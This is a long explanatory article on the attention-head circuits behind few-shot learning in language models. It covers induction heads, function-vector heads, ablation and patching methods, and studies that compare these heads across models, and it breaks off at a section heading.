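# How a circuit of attention heads explains few-shot learning in language models, and how far the explanation carries across tasks

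## What is few-shot learning, and what would count as a circuit for it?

Few-shot learning, or in-context learning, is a language model's ability to do a task after a few worked examples in its prompt, with no change to the model's weights. A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for each possible next piece of text. Its weights are the millions or billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how it computes. With the same weights, the network can produce opposites after a list of opposites and French words after a list of translations, so the adaptation must happen in the activations, the temporary numbers that the network computes as it processes the prompt.

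Each worked example is a demonstration: an input followed by its output, or label. The new input at the end of the prompt is the query. A very short few-shot prompt might ask for antonyms:

```
hot -> cold
tall -> short
big ->
```

A capable model continues with "small". Another prompt sorts sentences under invented labels:

```
The waiter was rude -> bar
A lovely evening with friends -> foo
The train was late again -> bar
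The garden looked wonderful -> foo
I would not go back there ->
```

Here the right answer is "bar", because complaints get "bar" and compliments get "foo".

The two prompts look alike but require different things of the model. "Big" and "small" often appear as opposites in the text language models train on, so the antonym prompt only has to indicate the task, and the weights can supply the answer, which never appears in the demonstrations. In the sentence prompt, the weights can still help tell a complaint from a compliment, but only the demonstrations link "foo" to a pleasant evening. If "foo" and "bar" were swapped in all four demonstrations, the right answer would become "foo", even though the sentences stayed the same.

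This difference has led to two lines of research. Work on tasks like antonyms centres on function vectors. A function vector is a sum of the outputs of a few model components, and it encodes which task to perform. For arbitrary labels, *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026), a preprint by two Stanford researchers, gives the most detailed account. It describes a lookup over the label positions in the prompt. Both are claims about circuits, and judging them requires knowing what the components are and what experiments can establish about them.

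### The parts of a transformer

These models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token position a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the description of this process that most later circuit work uses. It calls the running vector at each position the residual stream. The stream starts as a representation of the token, and each layer adds its output to it. That output stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, so components in much later layers can use information from early ones.

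Each layer has an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part. The MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, but they process each position separately. Only attention heads carry information from one position to another. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities. In the sentence prompt, the word "rude" can therefore affect the answer only if some chain of heads carries information about it to the last arrow.

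GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 attention heads, in 12 layers of 12. Qwen3-4B-Base, the four-billion-parameter model Gao and Gao used for most of their work, has 1,152, in 36 layers of 32. The heads in a layer run in parallel and each adds its own output to the residual stream, so it makes sense to study them one at a time.

What a head does splits into where it looks and what it copies. To decide where to look, the head multiplies the residual stream at the current position by one matrix to get an attention query, *q*, and multiplies the residual stream at the current and every earlier position *j* by another to get a key, *kⱼ*. (The attention query is a vector inside one head and has nothing to do with the query at the end of the prompt.) A third matrix gives each position a value, *vⱼ*. The head's output is then:

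```
weight on position j = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ/√d)

output               = W_O × Σⱼ (weight on position j) × vⱼ
```

Here *d* is the length of the key vector and *W_O* is the matrix that writes the result back into the residual stream. The first line is the softmax function. If three positions have scores of 2, 0 and 0, the first gets a weight of 0.79 and the others about 0.11 each, so a position with a modestly higher score gets most of the attention.

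A head's queries and keys determine its attention weights, and its values and output matrix determine what information it moves given those weights. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two operations are separable, so experimenters can change a token's keys without changing its values, or the reverse. Because the softmax makes the weights add up to one, a head must attend to something even when no token is useful. In that case, heads often attend to the first token of the prompt, which is known as the attention sink.

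### The induction circuit

The best-known circuit for learning from a prompt uses two attention heads in different layers. If a token A is followed by B and A appears again later ("A B ... A"), the circuit predicts that B comes next.

1. At the position of B, a previous-token head in an earlier layer attends one step back and writes the identity of A into B's residual stream. That vector now records both that the token is B and that A came before it.
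2. At the second A, a head in a later layer, the induction head, forms an attention query from A. Its keys come from the part of the residual stream where the previous-token head wrote, so the position that matches is B's, one step after the first A.
3. The induction head copies the identity of B into the residual stream at the second A, which raises the logit of B as the next token.

The second head depends on what the first one wrote into the keys. Consistent with this, Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in small models with two layers of attention but not in models with one. They also ran a two-layer model on sequences of random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the right places, even though statistics about which word usually follows another can't help there. When a token has not appeared earlier, these heads attend to the first position and copy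 nothing useful. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) then examined the role of induction heads in in-context learning more generally.

Literal induction solves neither of the two prompts above. "Big" doesn't appear earlier in the antonym prompt, and the query sentence doesn't appear earlier in the other. The arrow does recur, so an induction head at the last arrow would match the earlier arrows and copy whatever followed them, which is "cold" or "short" in the antonym prompt and an even mixture of "foo" and "bar" in the sentence prompt. The answer would have the right format, and in the sentence prompt it would be correct half the time. A working explanation must also include a way to match the query's content or identify the task.

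### The margin

To see what a component contributes, researchers need a number for how strongly the model prefers the right answer. Gao and Gao use the margin, the log-probability of the correct label minus the log-probability of the other label:

```
margin = ln P(correct label) − ln P(other label)
```

With natural logarithms, the margin is measured in nats. A margin of zero means the model gives the two labels equal probability, and a negative margin means it gives the wrong label more. The ratio of the right label's probability to the wrong label's is *e* raised to the margin, so at 2 nats the right label is about seven times as probable (*e*² ≈ 7.4). On Gao and Gao's prompts with twelve demonstrations, Qwen3-4B had an average margin of only 0.68 nats, which corresponds to a ratio of about two.

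When each label is a single token, the margin equals the difference between the two labels' logits, which is the measure many older studies use. The margin ignores every other token in the vocabulary, so a model can have a large margin between "foo" and "bar" and still be likely to output something else.

### Ablation, patching and steering

Ablation replaces a component's output with something uninformative and measures how much worse the model performs. The crudest version, zero ablation, sets the output to zero. But zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may rely on a head's average output as a constant, so removing it can cause damage that has little to do with the task. Mean ablation instead uses the head's average output over a set of reference prompts, which removes what varies between those prompts and keeps what they share. Resample ablation uses the head's actual output on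 another prompt, drawn from a suitable set.

The choice of reference prompts matters a good deal when studying few-shot learning. If a researcher averages a head's output over many antonym prompts, the average keeps anything the head writes on all of them, which may include the signal that the task is antonyms. Function-vector research uses this, but it is a problem for an experimenter who wants to remove the task information. Resampling can cause other problems. Gao and Gao report that their first version sometimes drew its replacement from the same sentences with the labels exchanged, which gave the model the opposite mapping. When they reran the comparisons with matched references, one result changed sign.

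An ablation can move the margin either way. When Gao and Gao mean-ablated a group of twenty upper-layer heads in Qwen3-4B, the margin fell by 0.74 nats, enough to erase the average preference for the right label on twelve-demonstration prompts. Ablating twenty random heads from the same layers changed it by 0.02 nats. This comparison matters as much as the effect itself, since removing any twenty heads might do some harm. When they ablated a different group of twenty-four heads, the margin rose by 1.39 nats, so those heads must have been pushing the model away from the right label.

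Activation patching is more selective. The experimenter takes two prompts that differ in one respect and saves the activations from the first. The experimenter then runs the second prompt, replacing a few chosen activations with the saved ones. If the output moves toward the first prompt's answer, those activations carry some of the difference between the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching from a prompt about the Louvre finds the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while patching from the same sentence in Italian finds the parts that track the language. Patching doesn't reveal parts that do the same thing on both prompts, however important they are.

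For the sentence prompt, one could change "The waiter was rude" to "The waiter was kind" and keep the label "bar". Gao and Gao made such changes to prompts with six demonstrations, and the margin fell by 2.87 nats. They then ran the original prompt, replacing only what the heads in layers 21 to 29 read at the label tokens with the values from the changed prompt. This lowered the margin by 2.35 nats, about four fifths of the full effect. As a control, they replaced a sentence with another of the same class and length, which changed the margin by 0.08 nats.

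A patch can also succeed regardless of what the model has learned. When Gao and Gao swapped the two labels throughout a prompt, the margin fell by 7.18 nats, and patching the keys and values at the label tokens in every layer reproduced the fall exactly. This result was guaranteed because the two prompts differ only at those tokens, so any effect of the swap must pass through those positions. The same would be true of a transformer with random weights. Only patches restricted to some layers, or to keys without values, can provide evidence about the trained model.

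Steering means adding a vector to the residual stream and checking whether this produces the behaviour. The vector can be found by subtracting the average activation on one kind of prompt from the average on another. Gao and Gao computed such a direction from prompts in which labels repeat and prompts in which every label appears once. Adding it at the end of single-use prompts in a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model raised the margin by 1.75 nats, while a random direction of the same length lowered it by 0.13. The method's weak point is the choice of vector size. Gao and Gao matched the size to the natural gap between the two kinds of prompt, having found in a much smaller model that too large a vector ruins the answer even when its direction is random.

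### Necessary and sufficient parts

These patching experiments can test whether a component is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour, two questions that are easy to confuse. A component is necessary if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if restoring it brings the behaviour back. Both tests use a clean prompt, which the model answers correctly, and a corrupted one, which it does not. Moving corrupted activations into the clean run tests necessity, and moving clean activations into the corrupted run tests sufficiency. Heimersheim and Nanda use a pair of toy circuits to show that the two tests are not symmetric.

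Suppose the answer requires one head to write the class of a sentence and another to read it. Corrupting either head makes the answer fail, so a necessity test identifies both. Restoring only one in a corrupted run doesn't fix the answer, because the other is still corrupted. Now suppose instead that two heads do the same job and either is enough. Restoring either one fixes the answer, but corrupting only one has no effect because the other still does the job, so a necessity test on single heads would miss both.

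Real models contain both arrangements, so a single test, applied one head at a time, can miss half a mechanism. Tests of sufficiency can also mislead, because a component late in the network receives the results of earlier computation, and restoring it restores those results too. For example, patching the clean residual stream into the last position after the last layer always restores the answer, but doesn't explain how the model computed it. A component that is "sufficient" in a patching experiment is sufficient given the rest of that run, which is little evidence that it could do the task by itself.

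### Three tests of a circuit

A circuit is a named set of components and connections that a researcher claims is responsible for a behaviour. The usual tests for such a claim go back to *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. GPT-2 small is tiny by present standards, but researchers still use the task as a test bed, for example in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

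Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 heads. Some detect that "John" has occurred twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. Two of the detectors are induction heads, but in this circuit their output signals where the repeated name stood and isn't used to copy the next word. A head named for its role in one task may therefore do something different in another.

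To find out whether the 26 heads were enough, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all the others. They took the means over sentences with three unrelated names, so that the averages would keep the grammar and lose the repetition. Write *M* for the whole model, *C* for the circuit, and *F* for the average logit difference. *C∖K* is the circuit with a set of parts *K* ablated, and *M∖K* is the whole model with the same parts ablated. The three tests are:

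```
Faithfulness:  |F(M) − F(C)| is small.

Completeness:  |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small
               for every set K of parts of C.

Minimality:    for every part v of C there is a set K of other parts of C
               such that |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.
```

Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit alone matches the model's performance. For the 26 heads the gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of the logit difference. This test is easier to pass than it looks, because a stripped-down version of the circuit, without the heads that oppose the answer or the backup heads, had a gap of only 0.1.

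A completeness test checks whether a faithful circuit leaves out parts of the mechanism. If a model has two identical copies of a mechanism and needs only one, a circuit containing one copy is perfectly faithful but gives only half the explanation. Ablating that copy in both the circuit and the full model reveals the omission, because the circuit fails while the model still works. Wang and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small. When they removed all the usual name-copying heads, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads copied the name instead. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit.

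Nobody can check every set *K*, since even 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, and the gap between the circuit and the model stayed small. But the paper reports that the circuit failed the hardest version of the test, in which they built up *K* one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible. This search found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly the size of the original effect.

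Minimality requires that a circuit contain no unnecessary parts. A circuit that contained every head in the model would be faithful and complete but would explain nothing. A head passes the test if there is some set of other parts whose removal makes the head's own removal affect performance. This allows a head to pass even if a backup compensates when that head alone is removed from the intact model. Every head in the circuit passed, though for some the effect was as low as 1 per cent of the original logit difference.

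All three tests left the MLPs intact. Ablating all the MLPs after the first layer destroys GPT-2 small's ability to do the task, so the circuit of heads is faithful only with the MLPs still running. The circuit also yielded a prediction that didn't involve ablation. If the model picks out the right name by detecting which name is repeated, mentioning the right name twice too should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated the right name, and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. An extra mention of the wrong name had no such effect.

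For the sentence prompt, a faithful circuit would still favour "bar" when every head outside it outputs its average over comparable prompts, and would switch to "foo" when the labels in the demonstrations are swapped. The circuit would be complete if removing some of its heads hurt the circuit and the whole model similarly. The same tests work on the antonym prompt, with "small" as the right answer and, say, "cold" as the wrong one. Passing them would establish a circuit only for antonyms, because, as Heimersheim and Nanda warn, patching results hold only for the distribution of prompts used to obtain them. Testing whether the same heads also translate words or label sentences takes a separate experiment.

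## Do a few heads carry few-shot learning across many tasks?

The evidence suggests that a few heads carry few-shot learning across tasks such as antonyms and capital cities. Disabling a chosen few per cent of a model's attention heads can reduce its few-shot accuracy much more than disabling the same number at random, even on tasks that weren't used to choose the heads. For several years, researchers disagreed about whether these were induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, or function-vector (FV) heads, whose outputs seem to identify the task.

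### Induction heads and the loss measure

The case for induction heads came first. In 2022 Olsson and colleagues proposed that these heads account for most in-context learning in large models. But they meant something broader than few-shot learning. A model usually predicts the later parts of a text better than the earlier parts, because it has more to go on, and they counted all of that improvement as in-context learning. They measured it with the model's loss, which for a single token is the negative log of the probability that the model gave it:

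```
in-context learning score = average loss on the 500th token
                            − average loss on the 50th token
```

A score of −0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the 500th token about one and a half times the probability it gives the 50th. The measure doesn't require demonstrations or a task. If a novel has already mentioned "the Dursleys" three times, predicting the name a fourth time lowers the loss just as learning a rule would.

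Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They counted a head as an induction head if, on a repeated random sequence, it attended to the token that induction would predict and raised that token's logit. These heads formed abruptly, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. In the same window, the models' advantage in predicting the 500th token over the 50th grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and stayed there for the rest of training. Single-layer models, which can't form induction heads, never gained much of this advantage.

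Two changes that happen together may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also altered the architecture. They mixed each key with the key before it, which does the job of the previous-token head:

```
new key at position j = s × kⱼ + (1 − s) × kⱼ₋₁
```

Each head learns its own value of *s*, between 0 and 1. With this change, one-layer models did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual. This is good evidence that induction is enough to produce the improvement in small models, though larger models could also have other mechanisms.

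The most direct evidence came from removing heads. In small models with attention layers and no MLPs, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. In small models with MLPs, removing induction heads also reduced in-context learning, but Olsson and colleagues considered this only suggestive evidence that induction was the main mechanism. They did not test removing heads from their full-scale models.

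For those models, Olsson and colleagues relied on correlations and on examples of what individual heads did. One induction head, in a model with 13 billion parameters, could match patterns as well as tokens. They gave the model lines that each followed one of four templates and ended with a number identifying the template. At the end of a line containing "January bird", the head attended mainly to a line with "April fish" and not to one with "grey bird", even though the latter names the same animal. On similar problems, about 65 per cent of its attention went to the right positions. A prompt that labels complaints "bar" and compliments "foo" needs a similar head, one that finds demonstrations of the same kind as the query and copies their label. But the example shows only where the head attends, and the model might have labelled the lines just as well without it.

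### Scoring a head by what it restores

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) started from few-shot prompts instead. They looked for heads that could restore the right answer when the demonstrations didn't help. Their procedure has three steps for each head.

1. Run the model on many correct prompts for one task, such as antonyms, and average the head's output at the last token. The queries differ from prompt to prompt, so the average mainly keeps what antonym prompts have in common.
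2. Run the model on a prompt with shuffled outputs ("hot -> short", "tall -> cold", "big ->") and record the probability of the right answer, "small".
3. Run the shuffled prompt again, putting the average from step 1 in place of the head's own output, and record how much the probability of "small" changes.

If *a(p)* is the head's output on a prompt *p*, and *p̃* is a shuffled prompt for task *t*, the score is:

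```
ā(t)        = average of a(p) over correct prompts p for task t

score(a, p̃) = P(right answer | p̃, with a's output set to ā(t))
              − P(right answer | p̃)
```

Averaging this over the shuffled prompts for each task, and then over tasks, gives the head's FV score. Here is the calculation for an imaginary head, with two tasks, two prompts per task and invented probabilities:

```
antonyms   prompt 1:  0.12 − 0.05 = +0.07
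           prompt 2:  0.13 − 0.10 = +0.03    task average = +0.05

capitals   prompt 1:  0.21 − 0.20 = +0.01
           prompt 2:  0.07 − 0.08 = −0.01    task average =  0.00

FV score = (0.05 + 0.00) / 2 = 0.025
```

This head gets a score of 0.025 even though it does nothing for capitals, the same score as a head that contributed 0.025 to both tasks. A high score therefore doesn't prove that a head contributes to many tasks. Todd and colleagues also looked at the tasks separately and report that the top heads had strong effects on many of them.

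In GPT-J, which has six billion parameters and 448 heads, they selected the ten highest-scoring heads. Most were in the early-middle layers, and at the end of the prompt they attended mainly to the demonstrations' outputs. An induction head would also attend there, because the prompt ends with an arrow and each output follows an earlier arrow. But not all ten showed the induction pattern on other text with repeated tokens.

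The function vector for a task is the sum of the selected heads' averages:

```
v(t) = Σ ā(t), summed over the selected heads
```

Todd and colleagues used the same heads for every task, and only the heads' average outputs changed. They built vectors in this way for more than 40 tasks, and adding a task's vector to a prompt without demonstrations can make the model do that task. They used more heads in larger models, with 20 in the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 100 in the 70-billion-parameter version, about two per cent of the heads in each.

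The score tests whether each head is sufficient on its own, so it can miss heads that only work in combination. Shuffling the outputs also leaves a lot of information in the prompt. A list of countries paired with the wrong capitals still shows that the answer should be a capital. On six tasks, GPT-J got 39.1 per cent of answers right with shuffled outputs, against 5.5 per cent with no demonstrations. A head that carried only the type of answer might therefore get a low score, because it would have little left to restore in a shuffled prompt.

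### Testing the two kinds of head against each other

Each account had been tested with its own measure, and largely separately, until Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared them in the same twelve models in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* The models, which have between 70 million and 7 billion parameters, are seven from EleutherAI's Pythia family, four sizes of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B.

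For the induction score, they generated 50 random tokens and repeated them. At each token in the second copy, they measured how much attention the head gave to the token that had followed it in the first copy. For the FV score, they followed Todd and colleagues, with ten demonstrations in each prompt and 100 prompts per task. They used 26 of the 37 tasks from that earlier work to score the heads, and measured accuracy on 19 others, made up of the remaining 11 and eight new tasks.

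The induction heads and FV heads are the top two per cent of heads on their respective scores, or about 20 of each in the largest Pythia model, which has 1,024 heads. The two groups had no heads in common in seven of the twelve models, and overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent in the other five. FV heads also tended to be in slightly deeper layers. But the scores weren't independent. In most models, a typical FV head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and a typical induction head ranked about as high on the FV score.

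This correlation makes a simple ablation hard to interpret. If removing induction heads lowers accuracy, the cause might be the loss of induction, or some of those heads might also encode the task. Yin and Steinhardt first ran this simple ablation, replacing the heads' outputs with their averages over the task dataset. Removing FV heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads, especially in the larger models, but removing induction heads still hurt more than removing random ones. As they removed more heads, up to 20 per cent of the model's total, the two effects converged and the two sets of heads increasingly overlapped.

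They therefore repeated the experiment with a method they call exclusion. When they removed induction heads, they skipped any head in the top two per cent by FV score and took the next one on the list. When they removed FV heads, they skipped the top two per cent by induction score. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads harmed few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing FV heads still did substantial harm. The difference between removing induction heads and removing FV heads grew with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, removing either kind had similar effects.

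The older measure is the difference between the loss at the 50th and the 500th token, which Yin and Steinhardt call the "token-loss difference" to distinguish it from few-shot learning. They computed it on 10,000 pieces of ordinary text. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected it more than removing FV heads, the opposite of the few-shot result. In models with fewer than 160 million, removing either kind had little more effect than removing random heads. The effect of induction heads also became less distinctive as models grew, so the evidence that they drive the token-loss difference is stronger for mid-sized models than for the largest ones.

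The finding about FV heads is partly circular. The FV score selects heads that make the right answer more likely on few-shot prompts, so removing them should lower few-shot accuracy. Testing on separate tasks shows that the heads matter beyond the tasks used in scoring, but they may still matter only for this style of task, since most of the test tasks came from the same collection or were variations on it.

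The finding about induction heads is more surprising, because the way Yin and Steinhardt chose them didn't make them likely to be dispensable. But the exclusion experiment removes induction heads while keeping the best FV heads, so the FV heads might be compensating for the loss, as the backup heads did in GPT-2 small. The experiment does show that the larger models can do these tasks reasonably well without their strongest pure induction heads, and that induction heads can't compensate in the same way for missing FV heads.

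### Why the earlier studies disagreed

Yin and Steinhardt attribute the conflict with earlier work to different measures, the correlation between the two scores, and the small size of some of the models. They consider the difference in measures most important. It explains much of the conflict with Olsson and colleagues, whose ablations tracked the token-loss difference, because Yin and Steinhardt agree that induction heads matter for that measure.

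It can't explain the results of *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024), which measured few-shot accuracy directly. The paper used two larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, and tasks whose labels were mostly "Foo" and "Bar". In one task, the model had to say whether a four-letter string repeated a pair, as in "X H X H". In another, it had to tell pairs of a fruit and an animal, such as "grape shark", from pairs of a piece of furniture and a profession, such as "couch soldier". With no demonstrations, accuracy on these tasks was close to chance, about 50 per cent.

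Crosbie and Shutova ranked heads by how well they found repeated tokens in random sequences, then ablated the top ones by replacing each one's output with its average over unrelated text. In Llama-3-8B with ten demonstrations, ablating the top one per cent of heads, about ten, reduced accuracy on repeated letters from 91.3 to 59.7 per cent. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers reduced it only to 85.9 per cent.

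They also tried a more selective intervention that left the heads in place but blocked their attention to the tokens an induction head would attend to. At the last colon in the prompt, for example, the heads could no longer attend to the labels that had followed earlier colons. The table gives accuracy with ten demonstrations and with the intervention applied to three per cent of the heads.

| Model and task | Full model | Induction heads ablated | Induction pattern blocked | Random heads ablated |
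|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repeated letters | 91.3% | 51.5% | 58.7% | 79.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 99.4% | 69.4% | 82.2% | 98.3% |
| InternLM2-20B, repeated letters | 88.1% | 72.5% | 61.2% | 84.1% |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 95.6% | 89.1% | 83.3% | 96.3% |

The effects extended beyond artificial patterns. On a standard task of judging whether a sentence is subjective, ablating one per cent of the induction heads in Llama-3-8B removed 63.8 per cent of the benefit the model got from ten demonstrations, while ablating random heads removed 11.8 per cent. When Crosbie and Shutova changed the labels of three standard tasks to "Foo" and "Bar", the same ablation reduced accuracy by around 20 per cent on each.

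These experiments don't control for the FV score. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that some of the heads Crosbie and Shutova removed also encoded the task, and that this caused the damage. This is plausible because in Yin and Steinhardt's own models, ablating induction heads also looked harmful until they spared the FV heads. Blocking attention to labels doesn't separate the two kinds of head either. Todd and colleagues found that FV heads also attend mainly to the demonstrations' outputs, so the block would disable an FV head as well as an induction head.

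Still, the explanation is a conjecture for these results. Yin and Steinhardt tested twelve models, but not Llama-3-8B or InternLM2-20B, and relied heavily on tasks such as antonyms, where the weights can supply the answer. A head that looks up and copies labels might be much more useful when the labels are arbitrary, like "Foo" and "Bar". One way to test this is to repeat Crosbie and Shutova's ablations while sparing the heads with the highest FV scores. Induction would seem dispensable for arbitrary labels too if accuracy held up, whereas a collapse would mean that each study is right about its own tasks.

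Crosbie and Shutova caution that high scores on repeated tokens are only a proxy for the induction mechanism, and that an ablation can't show that induction heads are the only part of the model that matters for few-shot learning.

Some attention heads copy meanings rather than literal tokens. A head that did only this might score low on repeated random tokens and so be missing from both studies' lists of induction heads. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, a 2025 paper, treats copying by token and copying by meaning as two separate routes. Olsson and colleagues had already found a head that seemed to do both. When a text was repeated in English, French and German, the head attended to the word in the earlier language that should come next, and it also scored 0.85 for matching repeated random tokens. It scored only 0.20 for copying the token it attended to, perhaps because later layers still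 had to turn its output into a word in the right language. Yin and Steinhardt's negative result therefore applies to heads that match literal tokens, and it leaves open how much copying by meaning contributes.

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, report that two kinds of attention head play distinct and complementary roles. Some specialise in recognising a task the model learned in training, and others in learning a new mapping from the demonstrations. If so, antonym tasks should depend mostly on the recognition heads and tasks with invented labels more on the learning heads, and no single ranking of heads would suit both.

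### Some FV heads start out as induction heads

The correlation between the two scores may originate in training. Yin and Steinhardt scored the heads in all seven Pythia models at eight checkpoints during the 143,000 steps of training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000, and their scores rose sharply, then levelled off or declined slightly. FV heads appeared at around step 16,000, and their scores climbed gradually until the end of training.

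Individual heads changed roles during training. Many of the heads that ended up with high FV scores had high induction scores early on, comparable to those of dedicated induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their FV scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed from a high FV score to a high induction score.

Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures about this. One is that induction heads are an early version of FV heads. On this view, the model learns induction first because it is simpler, and some heads later switch to a mechanism that works better for few-shot tasks. This would explain why the change goes only one way and why FV heads appear later in training and deeper in the network. However, some FV heads had low induction scores at every checkpoint. They apparently never passed through induction, so it can't be a necessary stage for each head. It might still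 be necessary for the model as a whole, and Yin and Steinhardt suggest testing this by removing induction heads during training to see whether FV heads still develop.

The other conjecture is that an FV head combines induction with some other mechanism. Its induction score would then fall during training because its attention has to serve several purposes, even though it can still do induction. This would explain the correlation, but it fits poorly with the ablations. Removing FV heads that do little induction does a lot of harm, when it should do little if few-shot learning depended on the combination.

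Neither conjecture fully explains the timing. Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the time induction heads appeared, long before FV heads did, and then kept improving gradually. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads produce the first gains and FV heads the later ones. This is reasonable, but it rests on curves that rise together, the same kind of evidence that first made induction heads look like the whole explanation. Ablating both kinds of head at the early checkpoints would be a better test.

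### Heads that push against the right answer

These experiments all measure how much a group of heads matters, but a group's total effect can hide opposing effects within it. Han-yu Wang (not the Wang of the GPT-2 small study) measured the direction of each head's effect as well as its size in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026). The experiments tested Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters on two families of artificial rules, hierarchical and modular, giving six combinations of model and rule family.

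Wang found heads that support the answer the rule requires ("writers") and heads that suppress it ("cancellers"). "Helping" and "opposing" are less confusing names, because Gao and Gao use "writer" for a head that copies a sentence's class into its label token. Across the six combinations, Wang identified 54 helping heads and 27 opposing heads, counting the same head each time it qualified.

The smallest model provides the clearest example. On the hierarchical rules, setting the helping heads' outputs to zero reduced support for the right answer by 0.248 nats, while doing the same to the opposing heads increased it by 0.288. Zeroing both groups together changed it by 0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero, so that test alone would have made these heads seem unimportant.

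Ignoring the sign of a head's effect also distorts the choice of heads. When Wang ranked heads only by the size of their effect, the ranking recovered mostly opposing heads for the hierarchical rules (9 of the 14 opposing heads and 1 of the 27 helping heads) and mostly helping heads for the modular rules (16 of the 27 helping heads and 1 of the 13 opposing heads).

Removing opposing heads should make a model more accurate, and when Wang set their outputs to zero it did, by between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points in all six cases. But the results depend on the method of ablation, as the accuracies show:

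| Rules and model | No ablation | Helping heads set to zero | Opposing heads set to zero | Helping heads set to average | Opposing heads set to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, 410M | 54.6% | 49.4% | 61.4% | 49.2% | 62.0% |
| Hierarchical, 1B | 57.6% | 41.6% | 60.0% | 43.0% | 61.8% |
| Hierarchical, 1.4B | 60.8% | 53.6% | 65.4% | 56.2% | 62.8% |
| Modular, 410M | 55.6% | 54.8% | 59.0% | 59.6% | 58.4% |
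| Modular, 1B | 54.6% | 31.2% | 58.2% | 63.4% | 56.4% |
| Modular, 1.4B | 56.2% | 55.6% | 59.8% | 63.0% | 56.0% |

Removing the opposing heads by replacing their outputs with averages improved accuracy in five of six cases, though mostly by less than replacing them with zeros did. But removing the helping heads this way also improved accuracy on all three modular tasks, by as much as 8.8 points, even though average support for the right answer fell by 0.31 to 0.40 nats. This can happen when a few prompts lose a lot of support while small gains on many others turn wrong answers into right ones. The division into helping and opposing heads is therefore clearer in average support for the right answer than in accuracy, at least on the modular tasks.

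Opposing heads attend less than helping heads to the demonstrations' labels and more to the fixed text at the start of the prompt, but Wang traced their suppression of the answer to information they take from the task itself. In one strongly opposing head, number 4 in layer 11 of the 410-million-parameter model, almost all the negative effect came from the label tokens. The effect shrank sharply when Wang kept the head's attention weights but shuffled which values they applied to, so the suppression depended on which labels appeared where.

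It is not yet clear how this bears on Todd and colleagues' FV heads. Their score can be negative, and they select the heads with the highest scores, so a head that consistently lowers the probability of the right answer in shuffled prompts would never enter a function vector. Wang selected heads by a different method and hasn't measured how far the two selections overlap. The FV score is also averaged over tasks, so a head that helps with one task and hurts performance on another could score near zero and be missed.

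Some heads do support the right answer on one task and oppose it on another. Wang took the groups of heads found on the artificial rules in the smallest model and ablated them on two word tasks with four demonstrations. The group that had opposed the right answer on the hierarchical rules supported it on antonyms, where removing the group lowered the right answer's logit by 1.56, but opposed it again on country capitals. Similarly, head 4 in layer 11 suppressed the right answer on both families of rules, slightly supported it on antonyms, and had almost no effect on capitals. The word tasks differ from the artificial rules in both the operation and the kind of answer, so it isn't clear which difference causes the switch. But finding the same head in two tasks is weak evidence that they share a mechanism until someone has checked whether the head supports or opposes the right answer in each.

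## How do separate demonstrations combine into one task vector?

On word tasks such as naming capitals or forming past tenses, demonstrations combine roughly by addition. Each demonstration leaves a summary at its own output token, and heads at the end of the prompt add these summaries, weighting some more than others. But the summaries aren't independent, because earlier layers have passed information from one demonstration to the next. On tasks that sort inputs into categories, there may be no single combined vector.

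Researchers study the combined vector in two forms. The function vector is built from the outputs of the FV heads. The task vector is the whole residual stream at the last token of the prompt, taken at one layer. Either can make the model perform a task without demonstrations. Todd and colleagues averaged their function vectors over many prompts, which hides how the demonstrations in any one prompt combine.

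### Demonstrations exchange information first

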